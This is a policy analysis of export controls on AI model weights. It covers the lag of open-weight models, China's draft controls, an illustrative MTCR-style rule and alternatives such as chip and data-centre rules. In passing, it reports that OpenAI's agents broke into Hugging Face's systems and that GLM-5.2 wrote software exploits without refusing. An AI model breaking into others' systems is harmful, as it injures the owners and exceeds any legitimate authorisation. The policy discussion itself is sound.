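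AISI tested only cyber skills and found the same four-month lag on a set of 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, its practice network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and few practice networks. It estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Kimi K3 then seemed to close most of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But British and American government evaluators found it much weaker at cyberattacks. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared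 with 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators also asked models to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The best American models wrote attacks that could run any code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

The evaluators did not convert these results into a lag in months. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the same network, so by that rough measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Kimi K3 also finished the network in one of ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

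The newest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, is also for cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists published models as trailing by six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. The estimate uses a different index from Epoch's May estimate, so it does not show that the lag has grown.

### What does a refusal buy?

Suppose an American developer releases a closed model, and a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable one L months later. If a foreign company asks for the American weights s months after the first release and the government refuses, the company can still download the rival's model at month L. The refusal therefore delays the company by at most L − s months, or not at all if the rival has already published.

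| When the company asks | Longest delay if L = 4 | Longest delay if L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| On release day | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 months later | 1 month | 5 months |
| 6 months later | None | 2 months |

A government would achieve more by refusing every new model than by refusing one, because the company would stay L months behind for as long as the lag lasted. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. If published models followed the same trend, a company four months behind could automate tasks half as long as the newest models could, and a company eight months behind could automate tasks a quarter as long.

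A missile design that met the Category I thresholds in 1987 still meets them, so it has stayed controlled for about 40 years. That is 60 to 120 times as long as a lag of four to eight months. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because a determined country can build its own missile sooner, as North Korea did. But that takes years, and it doesn't give everybody else the missile.

The calculation's two main assumptions are that rivals will keep publishing and that they don't need the denied model to catch up. The second looks reasonable for a ban on weights alone. Chinese developers have caught up without any confirmed theft of American weights, and those who train on an American model's answers need only remote access. If the United States restricted remote access too, L might grow.

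The lag might grow most for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results there. That would make sense if safeguards on American models block many answers about attacking software, since a developer training on those models' answers would have less to copy. This lag would then depend partly on how well developers control remote access to their models, which a ban on exporting weights would not change.

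The calculation also assumes that two models with similar scores are equal and that the recipient has the chips to run either. A buyer who wanted a model for ordinary programming might have found Kimi K3 a good substitute for an American one in July 2026, but an attacker who needed new ways to take over a browser would have had to wait longer.

### Will China keep publishing?

Beijing has begun to build a system that could slow the publication of models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Announcement 48, in which two ministries proposed on 16 October to add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, before the list became final, which China had not required in any earlier revision.

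Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, and they include the weights of large models above certain thresholds. Reports differ on how the thresholds work. In the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would cover models that were trained on "important data" and that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Important data roughly means information that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists important data as a separate ground for control and adds a third threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the controls it describes would cover more models.

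The draft distinguishes between weights and remote access in much the same way as the American rule of 2025 did. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that selling access through a programming interface would not.

China's proposed export controls are lenient towards open publication for now. The commerce ministry said technology already in the public domain would be exempt, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. New open-source releases would receive automatic licences once the developer had registered them. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases by 22 October.

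So the draft would still let Chinese companies publish models, but officials would get notice of each release and could later make the required licence harder to get. They might start by tightening controls on cyber capabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. If officials applied these controls strictly to general-purpose models, companies like Z.ai might have to withhold their most capable ones.

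The ministry says it worries that non-state groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure and defence systems. American officials have raised similar concerns about American models, so this may be one of the few areas where the two governments' interests overlap as Ford describes for nuclear weapons. The ministries took public comments until 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

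China's draft and the American rule both rely on fixed thresholds, which become outdated as developers learn to do more with less. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the second figure speculative. If both are right, DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed both models. A parameter threshold can instead become too low. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, so China's two-trillion threshold may soon cover models that are no longer exceptional. The MTCR's 500 kg threshold has aged more slowly because the weight of a nuclear warhead changes slowly. Ford advises writing rules about behaviour or effects where possible, so that they remain relevant when the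 technology changes.

### Who benefits from a few months?

The drone market suggests that buyers may turn to a supplier who attaches fewer conditions. National Law Review points out that Chinese models are already cheaper and downloadable, and that Washington cannot switch them off. It reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure leaves out customers who go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it exaggerates China's overall share. But governments that want independence from Washington are also building on Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates based its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to Qwen.

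These buyers may also get weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, and refused none of a series of tasks that involved writing software exploits.

A near-ban on weights would probably drive fewer customers to rivals than the drone rules did, because most customers could still use the models remotely. An order that cuts off remote access, like the June 2026 one, gives them a much stronger reason to switch.

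A few months can still be valuable to people who defend computer networks. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its defensive partners in April 2026, about three months before the July release of Kimi K3, apparently the first published model to finish The Last Ones. A software company can repair a lot of code in that time, though a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install the repairs.

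Published models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't.

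Most of the preparation time comes from developers keeping their weights closed and secure, which they have commercial reasons to do without a ban. A near-ban would add more only when a developer wanted to sell its weights or, if the rule covered first publication, to release them. The benefit would therefore usually be modest, but it could be large if an American company were about to publish a model whose abilities no Chinese developer could match for eight months.

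The benefit would also grow if the lag did. If chip controls worsened Chinese developers' shortage of computing power, or if Beijing started refusing licences for open releases, an export refusal that now delays access to a comparable model by four to eight months might delay it by a year or two. But Chinese companies have so far stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage, and AISI does not predict whether the gap will widen or close.

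## What would a Category I rule for weights have to say, and what are the alternatives?

A government that wanted those extra months would have to write the near-ban as clauses a licensing officer could apply. Nobody appears to have drafted any for model weights, so the clauses and cases below are illustrations. The clauses start from the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* and change that text where weights differ too much from missiles.

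### The clauses

The rule would list the weights of covered models as a separate product. The MTCR's provision on larger systems would carry over well. A server or robot sold with covered weights on its drive would need the same licence as the weights, because the buyer could copy them. Hardware that reliably kept the weights encrypted might qualify for the MTCR's exception for items that nobody can remove or copy, which would give chipmakers a reason to develop it. The rule would also have to cover fine-tuned and compressed copies, and parts of a file that a recipient could join together.

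Governments should base the threshold on tests of a few named abilities, such as attacking a computer network without human help, and use training computation only to decide which models to test.

A rule for weights could copy the MTCR's presumption of denial, but the MTCR has no automatic way to move an item out of Category I when buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. The 2025 American rule dropped its licence requirement altogether in that situation. A more cautious rule would drop only the presumption and review applications case by case, so officials could still refuse a buyer they had good reason to distrust.

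The MTCR lists undertakings that members should obtain before the rare transfers they approve. The end user states the controlled item's location and purpose, and may have to accept an inspection after delivery. Stating the location suits weights, because a licence could permit copies in only one building. Inspection is less useful, because weights are so easily copied. A rule for weights would have to add promises to keep records of use, to delete the weights when the licence ends and not to train another model on the model's outputs. It would also need new exceptions for a developer's own secure sites abroad and for its permanent foreign employees.

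Under the MTCR's wording, training code and methods would face the same presumption of denial as the weights. That seems too lenient for a complete package of code, data recipes and help from the engineers who wrote them. A buyer with enough chips could use it to make new models, much as the buyer of a missile factory can make missiles. The draft therefore applies the MTCR's absolute ban to such packages and leaves data centres to separate controls on chips. Ordinary training software would stay uncontrolled.

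The rule would also have to address published research, which control lists already exempt. Global Affairs Canada also excludes the minimum information needed for a patent application. The drafters could keep these exemptions and extend them to weights already online, but would have to treat the first publication of covered weights as a transfer to every country. They would also have to state that customers who receive only a model's answers have not received its weights. The MTCR has no equivalent clause, because missiles are not used over a network as models are.

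The partners would need to include every country with a developer above the threshold, which for now means China and the United States. They could start from the MTCR's no-undercut policy. According to BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*, the duty to consult covers "the same or similar items to the same end-user". A bank that could not get one developer's weights might ask a developer in another country for a different model, so the drafters would have to define all covered models as similar items. They would also have to count a buyer's subsidiaries as the same end user. A ban on undercutting would work better than a duty to consult, because a single approval could put copies beyond anyone's control. However, MTCR members have not accepted such a ban even for missiles.

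### Five illustrations

In the table, the middle column applies the MTCR's wording to covered weights without any changes, and the last column applies the draft.

| Case | MTCR wording unchanged | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies weights to its own data centre in an allied country | Presumption of denial | Allowed, on conditions |
| An allied government asks for weights to run on its own machines | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
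| A firm sells its training code and methods | Presumption of denial | Refused outright if the package is complete |
| A developer publishes weights | Unclear | Licence needed, usually refused |
| A foreign customer uses a model remotely | No licence | No licence |

In the first case, the MTCR's wording is too strict. It covers transfers to any destination beyond the government's "jurisdiction or control", even if the exporter keeps the item. Applied literally, it would push developers to serve the whole world from data centres at home. The draft would let the developer copy the weights to a foreign site if the site met a security standard and only the developer's staff could reach them. The host government would also have to promise not to demand a copy, since the developer's security measures would not protect the weights from a court order.

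The second case is the hardest on allies. Suppose the Dutch government wanted an American model for its intelligence service but did not want to depend on a company that Washington could order to cut off its access. The United States might make an exception, as it did when it approved Tomahawk missiles for the Netherlands. More likely, it would offer a model running in a Dutch data centre under the developer's control. That would keep Dutch data in the country, but Washington could still order the developer to switch off the model.

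Suppose that a developer in financial trouble agreed to sell its code and methods to a foreign conglomerate. Officials would refuse the sale regardless of the buyer. If the developer sold only one tool, they would ask whether a buyer needed it to train a model above the threshold. They would probably allow the sale of a tool for removing duplicate documents from training data, but would probably apply the presumption of denial to an unpublished method behind the model's skill at attacking networks.

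How the MTCR's wording would apply to publishing weights depends on whether officials treat them as technology or as a complete system. The draft would require a licence to publish, which officials would normally refuse. Once a rival had published an equally capable model, officials would have little reason to keep refusing. An American developer that wanted to publish might therefore have to wait for a Chinese company to do so first, an awkward result for a rule meant to protect American security.

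The foreign customer in the last case could use the model without a licence, because the weights would stay where they were. The government could still use its existing rules on technical data to control answers that contained missile technology. But the draft would not stop a customer from distilling the model or using it to attack somebody's network. Preventing that would still depend on the developer's checks on its customers.

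### Reviewing each sale separately

A government could instead treat covered weights like Category II items and review every application on its merits. The United States has already moved toward this approach for slower drones. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made a similar change for some AI chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would deny exports of certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it now reviews them case by case if exporters meet strict conditions. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check customers and remote access. A government with this policy would find it hard to justify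 a presumption of denial when a Brazilian hospital requests a model's weights.

Case-by-case review would let that hospital make its argument. But officials would have to predict what each buyer would do with a model that has thousands of uses, and they could not get the model back if they were wrong. They can more easily judge an application for a missile part, because the part has fewer uses and the buyer's missile programme gives some idea of which one the buyer intends. Case-by-case review therefore seems better suited to models that add little to what people can already download than to the first model with a dangerous ability.

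### New list entries and clearer rules

In a paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann recommends more modest changes to the existing system. One is to add specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or European Union control lists, with technical parameters that could make it easier to classify the models and training data behind a system. Brockmann also wants governments to publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software.

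His other proposals concern how buyers use AI. Governments would state which uses should trigger controls and which deserve the strictest treatment, with fully autonomous weapons as one possible example. Military end-use controls now cover unlisted items going to countries under a UN arms embargo. Governments would extend them to other high-risk destinations and buyers, which could include those who might use a model to commit grave human rights violations.

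These changes would help most with specialised products. A company selling a facial-recognition system to a foreign police force, for example, could look up whether it needed a licence. The changes would help less with frontier models, which can recognise faces among many other things. Lawful users would face little extra burden, and guidance would reduce some of the burden they already have.

Enforcement would still be difficult. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Officials cannot see most transfers of software and data, so they need specialised audits using digital forensics to detect and prove violations. Wassenaar also works by consensus and includes Russia, so the EU could probably act sooner.

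### Naming models, or publishing a test

Orders on named models are the fastest option and need only one government. But the June 2026 order on Anthropic cut off lawful customers overnight and gave other developers no test they could apply to their own models. BIS continues to add powers of this kind. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a new provision in the November chip rule lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified exports.

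Mayer Brown, in its analysis on Mondaq, suggests a temporary entry, which would be more predictable. BIS would publish it under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. The firm does not propose a threshold or review policy, so an entry could be as strict as Category I or as lenient as Category II.

This looks like the best first step if the United States wanted to control weights by itself. Officials would have to say what they were worried about, which the June order did not require, and they could revise the entry as models improved. But publishing an entry would not settle whether remote access is an export. A developer's foreign customers could still lose access if BIS claimed that the entry covered them.

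### Controlling chips and offering access

Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS would start with the hardware. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), he describes a regime that would control where advanced chips go and who accumulates them, license the data centres used for training, and monitor who is training very capable models. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful purposes. For example, a scientist could use one to make discoveries, but not to develop biological weapons.

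The bargain resembles the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with nuclear medicine and power in return for a promise not to build weapons. Access to the models would be remote, so developers could monitor their use. That access would also give countries a reason to join, whereas the MTCR explicitly gives its members no right to one another's technology.

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, doubts that the incentive would be as strong for AI. Nuclear energy requires a lot of capital and expertise, so countries want the agency's help, but it is not clear that they would need similar help to benefit from AI. This objection has become more persuasive since 2023, because a government can now download a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier without joining anything. The offer would probably still attract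 countries that wanted the best models for defending their networks, a task on which published models have lagged further behind.

The hardware controls would work without most of those countries, because a few suppliers make the chips and the machines that produce them. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told CyberScoop that controlling hardware was the best governance available, though not the best imaginable. He also warned that better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computing power, which weakens the controls over time. Robert Trager, a political scientist, raised a larger problem. He knows of no case in which major powers agreed to limit a technology that they considered very important for their security and for which they had no military substitute.

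Scharre acknowledges that one leaked model could defeat the controls on access. But the controls on chips would still limit how many copies the recipient could run and whether it could train a successor. That is a clear advantage over the draft rule, which would have nothing left to control once the weights had leaked.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The United States has adopted part of the hardware approach without the offer of access. The BIS rule of 19 November 2026, which removed the entry for model weights, also restricts renting American chips to Chinese companies in other countries.

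An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no general licence exceptions.

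The 2025 chip quotas used the same unit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists an H100 at 15,832 units, so it takes 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. It takes 223 of the newer B300s, at 54,000 units each.

This threshold is low for training a frontier model but high for running one. At 10^15 operations a second each, 757 H100s would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. They could complete the 9.7 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro in about 148 days, though a real run would take longer. Kimi K3 runs on one server with eight B300s, and a data centre could rent 27 of those servers to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold.

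Splitting the chips between sites does not necessarily keep an operator under the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts networked data centres together if they share work as a single unit. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

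To enforce this, BIS expects chip sellers to know who their customers' customers are. A seller has to obtain details of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether companies or people in the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

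The rule also comes close to controlling the use of models. According to both Holland & Knight and Jones Day (*United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), its preamble covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre might therefore need a licence to serve a Singapore start-up that rented enough American chips to sell a chatbot service to Chinese businesses, even if no Chinese company rented a chip or received any weights.

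The rule covers only exported chips, so as National Law Review points out, it does not apply to computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States. It also exempts data centres that serve only recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This spares some ordinary businesses, but most of the compliance work still falls on chip sellers and data centres outside China.

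Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. These governments therefore have a reason to help, although none of them had to agree to the rule. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but other law firms' summaries leave it out.

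The rule's legal basis is uncertain, as the June order's was. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. BIS has clearer authority over exporting a chip than over renting it out afterwards, so the provisions on later changes of use may be the easiest to challenge. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Choosing between them

| Option | What it would mainly stop | Cost to lawful users | States that must join |
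|---|---|---|---|
| Draft near-ban | Sales and first publication of covered weights | High for those who need their own copy, low for remote users | All with a developer above the threshold |
| Case-by-case review | Sales to buyers whom officials distrust | Delay and paperwork | The same |
| SIPRI's proposals | Specialised models for sensitive uses | Low | Wassenaar's members, or the EU alone |
| Orders on named models | Whatever the order covers | Very high if it covers remote access | One |
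| Published temporary entry | Exports of models above a stated threshold | Depends on the review policy | One |
| Scharre's regime | Training by unapproved developers, and some misuse | Moderate, from licensing and monitoring | The main chip suppliers, then countries that want access |
| November 2026 rule | Large-scale renting of chips by Chinese companies | Moderate, mostly for chip sellers and data centres | One |

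All three options that one state can adopt alone rely on American companies' lead in models or chips, and that lead is much larger in chips. Even the draft near-ban would not stop a developer in a non-member country from publishing its weights, but chip controls can at least slow the training of its next model.

Hardware controls would do more than a near-ban on weights for a government worried mainly about foreign developers catching up. But if the government were worried about one of its own developers selling or publishing a dangerous model, it would need a rule on the weights themselves. It could start with a published, temporary entry on its control list, with a presumption of denial for the few models that passed the tests, and drop the presumption once models with published weights caught up.
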